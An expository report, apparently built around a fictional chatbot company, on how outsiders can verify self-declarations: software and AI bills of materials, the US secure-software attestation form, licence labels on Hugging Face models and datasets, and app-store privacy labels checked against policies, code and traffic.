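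Prado and colleagues found that tools do not always agree, even when a project has a lockfile. They tested Syft, Trivy and cdxgen on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, after creating a fresh lockfile for each project. The table gives the average recall against those lockfiles.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |

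When the researchers deleted the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists in both languages. For JavaScript, cdxgen tried to install the packages and mostly recovered the full list. For Rust, it only read the manifest, and its recall fell to 3.2 per cent. (Trivy's score for Rust with lockfiles is lower here than in Zhou's study. The two teams used different releases of the tool, which may explain it.)

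The JavaScript scores are low because Syft and Trivy leave out many of the packages that developers use only to build and test a program. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development packages. In two other projects, which used different package managers, it listed both kinds. Prado and colleagues treat the omission as a design choice that Syft applies inconsistently. They call Trivy's behaviour an error, because it removes a development package but sometimes leaves that package's own dependencies on the list. In a different kind of error, cdxgen once read part of a code comment as a component called "for@license".

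Researchers disagree about whether development packages belong on the list. Earlier researchers counted them as false positives, since customers never run them. Prado and colleagues want them included because attackers have used them to get into software projects. SPDX and CycloneDX specify in detail how to describe a component but not which components to include, so a vendor and a checker can both follow the standard and still produce lists that differ by thousands of entries.

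### Files that no package record covers

A component list that matches the lockfile may still not match the product. In *Software Dark Matter*, Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026) searched container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software, for files that no package record accounts for. A list built from package records will miss these files. The study covered the images based on Debian or Ubuntu Linux among the 5,000 most downloaded on the public site DockerHub. On average, 30 per cent of the files in an image had no package record (the median was 21 per cent), and no image had a complete record.

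Many of the files were harmless, so this doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the components were missing. The share also depends on which files the researchers chose to ignore. When they kept only files that could influence the running program or that looked sensitive, about 1 per cent remained, but some of those were serious. The Jenkins project, which makes a widely used tool for building software, had published an image containing ready-made secret keys, so every copy had the same keys. Another image contained a password-like token that gave access to its developers' GitHub account. The developers had deleted the file containing the token in a later step, but anyone could still recover it from an earlier layer of the image.

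The finding most relevant to declarations is that 57 Jenkins plugins bundled a different version of a library from the one they declared. A buyer who checked such a declaration against a list of known flaws could conclude that the plugin was safe when it contained a vulnerable version. A bill of materials generated from the declared dependencies would repeat the error. Somebody has to open the plugin and look at the library to catch it.

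### When an accurate list raises a false alarm

People often use component lists to look for security flaws. A scanner compares each name and version with a database of known vulnerabilities and raises an alert for each match. Zhou and colleagues tested how often these alerts are right when the list is accurate. They took four projects in each of the study's four programming languages, mostly projects with a typical number of alerts, and read the code behind every alert. They could confirm nine of the 113 alerts. The other 92 per cent were false, mainly because the program contained the flawed package but never called the flawed part.

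This figure, which the researchers call a false positive rate, is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of true claims that a check wrongly flags. Sixteen projects are also too few to give a reliable figure for software in general. Still, a vendor that declares its product has no exploitable flaws has not necessarily lied if a scanner returns many warnings. Zhou and colleagues report that tracing which functions a program calls can remove about 62 per cent of the false alarms, but vulnerability databases often don't list the flawed function, so people have to do much of this work by hand.

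### What a mismatch proves

A difference between a vendor's list and a checker's is therefore a reason to ask questions, but poor evidence of a false declaration. The first step is to repeat the vendor's procedure with the same tool, release, settings and lockfile. If the difference disappears, the tools caused it. If it remains, the checker can look for the disputed component in the product itself. Even a confirmed error may be an oversight, such as a library that a programmer copied in years ago and nobody recorded.

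Vendors can also abuse this uncertainty. Reddypalle and colleagues point out that a vendor can plausibly blame a missing component on the limits of its tools, which makes any requirement for accurate lists hard to enforce. A registry could make this excuse harder to use by requiring vendors to state which tool they used and at what stage of development they used it. CISA's 2025 draft includes both items. All three tools that Prado and colleagues tested recorded their own name, but only cdxgen recorded the stage.

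Agreement between two lists needs the same caution. If Tarn and its checker both run Syft on the same JavaScript lockfile, they will probably omit the same development packages, and the perfect match will show only that they used the same tool.

### Extending the list to AI models

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the model, its data and its documentation to the list of software. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose fields that include a hash of the model file, the source of the training data and the settings used to run the model. The fields differ greatly in how an outsider could check them.

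Anyone who has the model file can recalculate its hash, and a mismatch is much stronger evidence than a disagreement over package names, if both sides mean the same file. Wang and colleagues found two tools reporting different hashes for a file called COPYING in the same project. An outsider can also read the model's size and structure from its files. But the files do not list the training data, so the outsider has to rely on the developer's word for that unless the training software made a signed record at the time.

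*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) reports the largest test so far of what a tool can gather from public repositories. The study covered the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. For each one, it used OWASP's AIBOM generator, which collects information from the model's page and files. The first two columns below come from the study's results, and the third gives the evidence that a check would need.

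| Field | AIBOMs with an entry | Evidence for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% | The model's repository |
| Licence | 73.1% | Licence files and the terms of earlier models |
| Type of tokenizer (the part that splits up text) | 61.7% | The model's configuration files |
| Training datasets | 39.4% | The developer's training records |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% | Tests of the model, in part |
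| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% | The developer's records and new tests |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% | Records from the developer or data centre |

The fields easiest for an outsider to regenerate are mostly the ones already filled in, while the emptiest ones depend on the developer. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69.

The study measures completeness, not accuracy, so a developer who names the wrong dataset gets the same credit as one who names the right one. A completed field can also be uninformative. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that went beyond placeholder text.

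The generator also affects the results, as Erfan and colleagues acknowledge. Every AIBOM lacked intended use, ethical considerations and training information. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 developers had described what their model was for. More likely, the generator does not pick up this information from the page, or puts it somewhere else. A registry that marked developers down for these gaps would be penalizing them for a fault in the software, much as with GitHub's missing suppliers.

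### The American attestation form

A component list describes something an outsider can examine, whereas the US government's secure-software form covered how vendors worked, which is harder to see from the product. The government introduced the form in response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and some smaller ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its product, so a component list regenerated from the source code would have shown nothing wrong.

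CISA released its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* on 11 March 2024, and vendors could file it in an online repository or by email. In the draft version, reproduced in Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*, the company states that it "presently makes consistent use" of listed practices, including separating and protecting the systems on which it builds software and regularly logging and auditing who has access to them. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* explains that the chief executive could sign the final form or delegate signing to an employee with authority to bind the company. A vendor that submitted an outside assessment did not have to sign. Vendors also did not need separate attestations for other companies' software inside their products.

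Vendors supplied little evidence with their signatures. SAFECode points out that companies only had to state that they followed the practices, not produce a document describing their process and evidence. Agencies could also ask for a component list, but even a perfect list would not have shown who had access to the build systems.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered CISA to verify that vendors' attestation forms were complete and to validate a sample of them against supporting evidence. President Trump withdrew those instructions in June. The basic attestation requirement survived, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Vendors still had to sign the forms, but the government had dropped the only check that could have indicated how many of them were true.

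On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, ended the mandate with memorandum M-26-05. OMB called the process burdensome and unproven, and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the danger of insecure hardware. The point about hardware is fair, since the form covered only software. The complaint that the process was unproven is weaker because the same administration had cancelled the sampling seven months earlier, although even if every sampled form had been true, that would not have proved that the form made software safer.

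SAFECode's main complaint about the form was that it covered too few of the practices in NIST's guidance. But SAFECode liked having a single standard, because one attestation was valid for the whole government and agencies did not need scarce experts to write their own rules. If each agency now writes its own form, vendors will have to prepare a separate package for each, and SAFECode thinks that time would be better spent making software more secure. This is a good answer to the argument about burden, at least for companies large enough to sell to several agencies.

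The memorandum allowed agencies to keep using the form and to require a component list on request. Mayer Brown notes that agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware. For cloud services, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) tells agencies that want a list to specify one for the live production environment. That list should match what the agency uses more closely than one made from source code, but the vendor runs the servers, so it would normally have to generate the list.

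## Checking licence labels against files and upstream sources

Tarn, the invented chatbot company, declared that it used only licensed datasets. Suppose its only evidence is the "Apache-2.0" label on the Hugging Face page of the model it adopted in September. Component-list tools often get licences wrong, but even a correct copy of the label only shows what the uploader entered. An outsider can make two further checks, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. The first is whether the repository contains the licence's text and the accompanying copyright notices. The second is whether the licences of the datasets and earlier models used to build the model allow the label.

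### What a label promises

A licence gives other people permission to use a copyrighted work, usually on conditions. An uploader who puts "MIT" on a model's page grants the permissions in the MIT licence and implies that they have the right to do so. The main types of licence impose very different conditions.

| Type | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, CC BY | Credit the creator and, for software licences, keep the licence text and notices |
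| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Release any work based on the original under the same terms, with its source code |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Release any adaptation under the same licence |
| Non-commercial or no-derivatives | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | Make no commercial use, or share no altered versions |
| Use-restricted | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Avoid the listed uses and pass the restrictions on |
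| None declared | | The creator keeps all rights |

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses similar definitions of copyleft and share-alike. It treats a permissive label on something derived from copyleft material as an inherent violation, but notes that the application of these software rules to AI models is still unsettled.

Use-restricted licences are the newest type. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the models it examined had a custom licence with rules on acceptable use. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above certain user numbers and forbids using Llama to train competing models. A familiar licence name can also mislead if the developer has changed the terms. Willison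 (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model under a "modified" MIT licence, with an extra paragraph requiring very large commercial users to give credit.

### Looking for the licence in the files

In February 2026 a research group at Queen's University in Canada published an audit of whether permissive labels come with the documents the licences require. The researchers began with the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, where an uploader can name a model's licence, training datasets and base model. They used this metadata to link datasets to models. To link models to applications, they searched GitHub for Python programs that load a model by name. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application.

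They then kept the chains labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause throughout. They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts and copyright statements, on files in each repository with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE or README. A repository passed the text test if these files contained at least 90 per cent of a standard licence, and the notice test if ScanCode found at least one copyright statement.

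| | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

In the sample, 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the licence text. Well-resourced publishers did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations, seven had both the text and a notice.

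Picking files by name could have missed licences stored in odd places, so the researchers also scanned every file in 1,089 repositories. The name search had missed every licence in 15 per cent of the applications, but in only about 2 per cent of the models and 1 per cent of the datasets. The search method therefore does not explain the missing licence text on Hugging Face, though the applications may do slightly better than the table suggests. These figures come from the preprint, and the final paper's may differ because in June the group released a rebuilt dataset (SAILResearch, 2026) that rejects links based only on a comment or on code that never runs.

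The contrast with GitHub probably has more to do with how the two websites work than with how careful their users are. GitHub's conventions encourage developers to put a licence file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face asks for a tag on the model's page. About 97 per cent of the datasets mentioned their licence only in the README file, which holds that tag.

The legal effect of the missing text is arguable. Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes on a work to include the text, and the researchers warn that reuse without it may fall outside the permission. But a company that publishes its own model is not bound by the conditions it sets for others, and its "apache-2.0" tag is at least good evidence that it meant to grant that licence. Apache-2.0 also requires people to keep the copyright notices a work already has, so if a model has no notice, its users have none to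 keep. The case is stronger against somebody who copies another person's model and leaves out its notice. The researchers found that of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, only 121 preserved the model's notice.

Most publishers could copy in the missing licence text in a few minutes, so the check proves little about whether they have the right to license the material. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label. Its distributors could have passed the text test by adding a perfect copy of the MIT licence, although they had no right to license the books. The test might also pass a licence like Kimi K2's, because an extra condition can appear below the complete standard wording.

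### Following the label upstream

Earlier audits had found gaps at the start of the chain, in the licence labels of datasets. In 2023 researchers working with lawyers traced the licences of popular training datasets and found that hosting sites listed more than 70 per cent of them as "unspecified". A later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although more than 80 per cent of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions.

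Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian group, followed licences all the way to applications in *Don't Trust the Label*. Their July study covers 232,270 chains with every type of licence. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted vague entries such as "other" as undeclared, and some of those will be custom licences.

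A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence listed an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had no declared licence, but 208 of the 243 models that listed it had a definite one. If the owners of a few dozen such datasets stated their terms, many chains would be much easier to check.

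Jewitt and colleagues checked whether the type of licence on the dataset reappeared on the application in the 87,639 chains with a declared licence at every step. Permissive licences reappeared in 95.1 per cent of cases, while every type with stronger obligations reappeared in under 7 per cent. For example, 15,678 chains began with a share-alike licence, and 739 of them still had one on the application. The replacement was usually a permissive licence.

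The permissive figure is less impressive than it looks because most software on GitHub has a permissive licence, so the labels at the two ends often match whether or not anybody checked. The February audit had found that the notices permissive licences require people to pass on almost never reached the application.

The low figures are also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the researchers' term "laundering" suggests. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a use-restricted licence, and of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 did not declare one of that type. But a program that loads a model by name usually downloads it from Hugging Face when it runs. The program's MIT label then covers only the program, and StarCoder's terms are still on StarCoder's page. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group,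 notes that AI licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms even if its own code is under a different licence. A developer could therefore comply under an MIT label by adding a file with those terms, so checking compliance requires opening the repository.

A larger limit is that only 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face declare any training datasets, while about 30 per cent name a base model. The upstream check compares one declaration with another, so it can't find a conflict with a dataset's licence if the uploader lists no datasets. Jewitt and colleagues say they cannot tell whether developers who disclose their data handle licences better or worse than the rest. Finding undeclared data requires methods that examine the model itself. If Tarn's new model declares no datasets, this check can only report them as "unknown".

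### The datasets behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The July study's main example is a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It has an Apache-2.0 label, and 1,656 applications in the study use it. The February audit had already found that its repository lacked the full licence text. Its publisher did better than most on disclosure, however. The model card for sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* names 21 training datasets:

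| Material | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | stackexchange_xml, ms_marco, gooaq, yahoo_answers_topics, search_qa, eli5, natural_questions, trivia_qa, QQP, PAQ_pairs, WikiAnswers |
| Scientific papers | s2orc, SPECTER |
| Sentence pairs for testing logical inference | snli, multi_nli |
| Shortened or reworded text | sentence-compression, altlex, simple-wiki |
| Instructions, picture captions and code | wikihow, flickr30k-captions, code_search_net |

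According to Jewitt and colleagues, nine of the 21 datasets have no declared licence, three have share-alike terms, and the remaining nine declare something else. Without a licence, the creators keep all their rights by default. A checker should still look at the original website or paper for each of the nine unlicensed datasets, since terms may exist that nobody copied to Hugging Face. If there are none, the model's developers need another legal basis for having used the data, such as an exception in copyright law.

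One of the share-alike datasets is snli, the *Stanford Natural Language Inference* collection, which is licensed under CC BY-SA 4.0 according to its page. The share-alike condition applies to the model only if the model counts as an adaptation of that collection. If it does, the publisher should have released the model under the same licence, and the Apache-2.0 label is wrong. A reader can identify this question from the label and the dataset page but can't answer it from them alone.

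The snli page in turn lists two earlier sources, the picture collections Flickr30k and Visual Genome. Flickr30k captions also appear in the model's list as a separate dataset, so a checker would have to trace them by two routes. That second copy is one of eight datasets from an account called embedding-data, which seems to repackage existing collections. A repackager's licence label is another declaration that can be wrong.

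*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports an incorrect licence label in the model's training data. The page for the Tamil Alpaca dataset gives its licence as GPL-3.0, but the original Stanford data has a non-commercial licence. A checker who read only the dataset page would look for GPL-3.0 obligations and miss the non-commercial restriction.

Verifying a licence sometimes requires checking individual files. The Stack v2 is a large collection of code for training models, made up of code with a permissive licence or no stated licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) compared files that appear in several projects with a historical archive of open-source code. According to the archive, more than 60 per cent of these reused files came from a different original project than the one The Stack had recorded. Between 27 and 37 per cent of the files with a wrong origin also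 had a different licence in the original project. Even the smaller version of the collection contained hundreds of thousands of files that originated in projects with restrictive licences. Checking labels could not have found them, because the projects The Stack copied them from did have permissive labels or none.

### How much depends on the rulebook

Checkers also need rules for deciding which licences conflict, and their choice of rules greatly affects how many violations they find. In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues applied three sets of rules to the same links between models and applications. Their own rules, which include the duties in AI licences, flagged 35.5 per cent as violations. A European Union compatibility table flagged 3.2 per cent, and a table from earlier academic work flagged 1.1 per cent.

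Most of the difference comes from permissively licensed applications that include use-restricted models. This combination made up 84.9 per cent of the violations under the group's rules, and traditional tables barely cover use-restricted licences. The group is right that a table without these licences misses real duties. But if an application can satisfy those duties by including the model's terms, a rule that compares only the two labels will also flag developers who have included them.

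The researchers calculated that choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts at this stage. The rest need a different model or different data, because changing the application's licence can't remove, for example, a model's restriction on commercial use.

In a separate study, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied stricter rules and found an even higher rate of conflict, 52 per cent of 68,778 chains. They treated any right that a licence doesn't mention as forbidden, and they counted MIT and Apache-2.0 as conflicting because the two differ on patents and attribution. Software developers routinely combine these licences, so few companies would act on that warning. Missing licences were another large source of conflicts.

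The team built a tool that uses language models to extract the terms of a licence. When the best version reported a term from an AI licence, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The team then sent 60 of the tool's findings to popular projects, choosing cases that the developers could fix. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, nine denied it and 40 had not replied, so only slightly more than half of those who answered agreed with the tool. A developer's denial doesn't settle the matter, but a registry that published such findings automatically would accuse many people who disagree with its rules. The confirmed cases were still worth finding. In one, an Apache-2.0 model had been trained on a non-commercial dataset, and its developer fixed the problem. One of the affected models had more than 107 million downloads.

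### Whether a model inherits its data's terms

The upstream check assumes that a dataset's licence applies in some way to a model trained on that dataset. Nobody has settled whether it does, and careful developers have acted on opposite assumptions.

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch training collection, says that training arguably transforms or translates the data into the model's weights, so the model could be a derivative work, meaning an altered version of the original. The builders assumed that it is and left out all no-derivatives data. They also left out share-alike data, because a commercial developer might not want to release a model on those terms.

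*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describes an extreme case. A programmer trained a tiny model to memorise and print the 1994 source code of the Linux kernel, which is licensed under the copyleft GPL, then published the weights under MIT. The programmer argues that storing a text as weights, like compressing it into an archive, should not let anyone replace its licence. This is persuasive for a model that reproduces the whole work, but much less so for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces lists of numbers and no text.

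*Agaram 2.5B* argues the opposite, that a model trained on a dataset is not a copy or an adaptation of it, but concedes that this is "a position, not a settled legal question". The Tamil developers released the model under Apache-2.0, are seeking legal review, and list the material with conflicting terms in a NOTICE file so that users can judge for themselves.

This side can also draw on American fair-use law. If the law allows training without the owner's permission, a developer may not need the dataset's licence and so may not be bound by its conditions. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Another American court rejected a fair-use defence where the developer's product competed with the source of its data. Contracts can also apply when copyright doesn't.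 *Agaram 2.5B* notes that the terms of service of one text-recognition software supplier forbid customers to train models on its output without written permission.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a medical researcher's more cautious approach. The researcher trained one model on all the available articles but kept it private because 1,226 of them had restrictive terms or no stated licence. The released model was trained for this task only on permissively licensed articles. The paper acknowledges that its starting weights came from another model whose training abstracts nobody had checked one by one.

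*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains why the argument is so hard to resolve. Software licences are fairly clear about what it means to modify or merge code, but a model can pass something on through further training, its outputs, or a second model trained on those outputs. If a court decided that models inherit copyleft terms, the remedy could be expensive. Black Duck, which sells licence scanners, says a developer would have to retrain the model, and that this is usually impractical.

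Until courts decide, a registry should not mark Tarn's entry as false just because its model was trained on a share-alike dataset. It could ask Tarn to list each dataset with its licence and state which legal position it relies on, much as the Tamil developers did.

### What supports a label in ordinary software

Licence labels on ordinary software also begin as declarations, but more people have reason to check them. Companies run scanners such as FOSSology and Black Duck, which follow declared licences through package managers and warn about conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that does this along the chain from a Hugging Face dataset to a GitHub application. Companies that ignore the warnings can also face lawsuits. A court in Milan held that a company had retroactively lost its permission by breaking the conditions of a permissive licence, and in 2024 a French appeal court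 awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL.

Despite all this, ordinary software still has licence problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues cite a study that found incompatible licences in 73 per cent of 1,846 GitHub projects. Other researchers checked 3,500 repositories from leading software companies for borrowed code and counted about 32,000 violations. These figures also depend on the rules used to identify problems, but they suggest that AI developers are neglecting an obligation that many software companies also meet imperfectly.

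ISO/IEC 5230 is a voluntary international standard that companies can adopt to show customers they take licences seriously. It comes from OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project, and covers a company's process for handling open-source licences, so conforming to it doesn't show that the licences in any particular product are right. A company can certify itself, ask for an independent assessment, or obtain a certificate from an outside body. OpenChain recommends self-certification, a declaration in ISO/IEC 17000 terms, which consists of answering a series of yes-or-no questions.

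OpenChain's *ISO/IEC 5230 Conformance Guide* says that self-certification is enough for many business partners but that an outside certificate is the most credible. The German car-parts maker ZF chose outside certification. Its open-source office wrote the procedures, an auditor examined them in February 2025, and the certificate followed in March. ALVPHA Tech, a small German company, certified itself. Its announcement, published by OpenChain, is unusually clear that this is not independent certification of the company or of its customers' products.

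The best evidence comparing self-certification with outside certification concerns buyers' choices. *Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which corporate software buyers chose between hypothetical suppliers. Self-certification made a supplier more attractive, especially to buyers who knew the standard. An outside certificate had a stronger effect, particularly on buyers who saw open-source software as risky. Overall, buyers were about 2.5 times as likely to choose a supplier with an outside certificate as one that had certified itself. The researchers conclude that self-certification can be a viable substitute for outside certification.

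Self-certification can substitute for an outside certificate in winning a sale, but the experiment did not measure whether self-certified suppliers make more licensing mistakes. There seems to be no published comparison. Researchers could make one by scanning products from self-certified and externally certified suppliers with the same tool and rules, then asking lawyers to review a sample of the conflicts. They would need to match the companies by size, because a firm that can pay for an outside audit can probably also afford a better licensing department.

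## Checking privacy declarations against what an app does

App stores provide more evidence on the accuracy of self-declarations than any AI registry, because an outsider can download an app, read its code and record what it sends. Apple has required developers to complete a short privacy form since December 2020, and Google has since July 2022. These forms are self-attestations, and the stores publish the answers as a label on the app's page.

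### What the forms ask and what the stores check

Apple's form covers 32 items of data, such as precise location and device ID. For each item the app collects, the developer selects one or more of six purposes and states whether the data is linked to a person's identity or used for tracking. A developer whose app collects nothing can choose "Data Not Collected". Google's form covers 38 types of data, separates what an app collects from what it shares with other companies, and includes questions about encryption and deletion. Both stores require developers to cover other companies' code inside the app, such as an advertising library, in their answers.

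Apple and Google define data collection and sharing narrowly. Under Apple's rules, an app collects data only if it sends the data off the phone and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) lists Google's exemptions, which include one for data that the developer processes only briefly and another for transfers to service providers. An Android app can therefore send data to an outside analytics company and truthfully declare that it shares no data.

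Apple states that it does not verify developers' privacy answers. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that Google reviews apps and sometimes rejects a form, but does not systematically check accuracy. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023), developers said that Google looks for undeclared data but does not object when they declare data the app never collects. In May 2023, only 47 per cent of Android apps with at least 1,000 downloads had a privacy label.

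### Comparing one declaration with another

The easiest check is to compare the label with something else the developer has published, usually the privacy policy. This requires only public documents and software that can read them, so researchers can check a large share of the apps in a store.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to compare the labels and policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Developers had chosen "Data Not Collected" for 172,924 of them, but only 4,359 of those apps had a policy with a matching statement. The paper therefore reports that 97 per cent of these labels conflict with the policy. That figure is probably too high for the store as a whole, because the study excluded apps when its software found nothing about data collection in their policies, and some of those may have been simple apps with honest labels.

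A developer's privacy label in one app store can also be checked against its label in the other. In *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2023), the same Wisconsin group matched 165,000 apps across the two stores by name, policy and website, and found inconsistent labels for 51.5 per cent. Some of these differences are legitimate, since the two forms use different definitions and the two versions of an app may contain different advertising code.

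Two studies from 2026 compare Google's labels with privacy policies. Khatun and Bello covered 6,051 apps collected in August and September 2025. For each of Google's 14 broad categories of data, they recorded whether the policy and the label each declared it. The two disagreed in 33 per cent of cases for collection and 31 per cent for sharing, and more than 90 per cent of apps had at least one disagreement. Usually the policy mentioned data that the label left out.

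Most apps do not use most categories, so two careless documents would often agree by leaving the same boxes empty. Khatun and Bello corrected for this with a standard measure, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The labels and policies scored about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. The low sharing score may be partly due to vague policies. If a policy said only that the company "may share your information", the researchers assumed that it shared everything it collected. However, they report that the sharing score was still lower than the collection score when they changed this rule.

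*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,770 popular games and 1,711 other apps. Many developers use one policy for several apps, so the researchers compared each policy with the label of the most downloaded app that used it. They found a mismatch for 53 per cent of 3,400 games and 61 per cent of 1,254 other apps.

A mismatch between a label and a policy doesn't show which is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt the policy. Lawyers often write policies broadly to cover future uses, and one policy may cover a website and a dozen apps. About 65 per cent of the apps that Ali and colleagues evaluated seemed to have policies based on templates. Silva and colleagues found many kinds of data that appeared in a game's policy but in neither its label nor its code, so the label may well have been more accurate in those cases.

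As with component lists, agreement proves little, because a developer who overlooks an advertising library will probably leave it out of both documents.

### Reading the code

Static analysis means examining an app's code without running it. The checker needs the app file and a list of the system functions that return each kind of data. For example, if an iPhone app's file does not contain the name of the function that returns the phone's advertising identifier, the app probably doesn't read that identifier. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) searched 366,685 iPhone apps this way and found 161,262 that could read data covered by Apple's form.

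The method can also find other companies' libraries. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal and colleagues examined the 15,000 most popular Android apps whose developers declared no data sharing, and found an advertising or analytics library in 42 per cent. They call this clear evidence of under-reporting, which goes a little too far, because some of the analytics companies may count as service providers, and developers don't have to declare sharing data with those. The advertising libraries are harder to excuse, because Google requires developers to declare a library that combines data from many apps to build advertising profiles.

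Code that can collect data may never run. Silva and colleagues found evidence of possible access to location in 98.3 per cent of the games they examined, counting both the permissions each game requested and the functions named in its code. The share of games that actually track location is probably lower, because many games include large libraries and use only part of them. Static analysis can also miss code that an app assembles or downloads while running. Even when the analysis finds a working function that reads a person's location, the checker still has to establish whether the app sends the result anywhere.

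### Running the app

Dynamic analysis means running the app and recording what it does. It is the strongest of the three checks because it can catch data leaving the phone, but it takes much longer. Xiao and colleagues could test about 600 apps a day on four iPhones, after removing Apple's restrictions from them.

Their program tapped through each app for three minutes while other tools recorded the values the phone gave the app and decrypted the app's internet traffic. The TED app's traffic, for example, contained a long code identical to the advertising identifier the phone had just supplied, so the app had collected it. To detect data that did not come from the phone's own functions, such as something a user types in, they searched the traffic for 197 telltale words. A trained model then estimated the purpose of each transfer from clues such as who received the data.

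Of the 5,102 apps that ran successfully, 3,423, or 67 per cent, had labels that did not match their behaviour. Most of these apps sent data that the developer had not declared, and others had labels that gave a wrong or incomplete purpose for the data. The apps date from 2021 and 2022. The researchers chose them from apps that could read sensitive data or whose label and privacy policy disagreed, so the share of mismatched labels across the whole store was probably lower.

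In a test on apps that students had also explored by hand, 89 per cent of the mismatches the program reported were real, but it found only 61 per cent of those the students had identified. It could not get past many login screens, and three minutes is too short to reach every part of an app.

In 2,346 of the apps in the study that sent undeclared data, the label and the policy agreed with each other but both left the data out, so comparing the two documents would not have revealed the omission.

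The more serious limit is that the recording stops when the data reaches the company's servers. Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier. According to their labels, only News links it to the user's identity. The traffic cannot show whether this is true, because the linking would happen on Apple's servers, so Xiao and colleagues did not test that part of the label in any app. A traffic recording also cannot show how long a company keeps data, or whether it sells the data or trains a model on it.

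### Why the rates differ

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 172,924 iPhone apps labelled "Data Not Collected" | Label and policy | 97% |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 165,000 apps in both stores | Apple's label and Google's label | 51.5% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 Android apps | Label and policy, at least one difference | Over 90% |
| Silva and colleagues | 3,400 Android games | Label and policy | 53% |
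| Silva and colleagues | 1,254 other Android apps | Label and policy | 61% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 selected iPhone apps | Label and behaviour | 67% |

None of these figures measures how many developers lie. Ali's 97 per cent applies only to developers who made the most absolute claim on the form, which a single sentence in a policy can contradict. The figure of over 90 per cent comes from counting an app as inconsistent if any of 14 categories differs, so small errors by the software add up. If the software misread one category in twenty at random, about half of all apps with matching documents would show a mismatch. The disagreement rate of about a third per category is a better guide.

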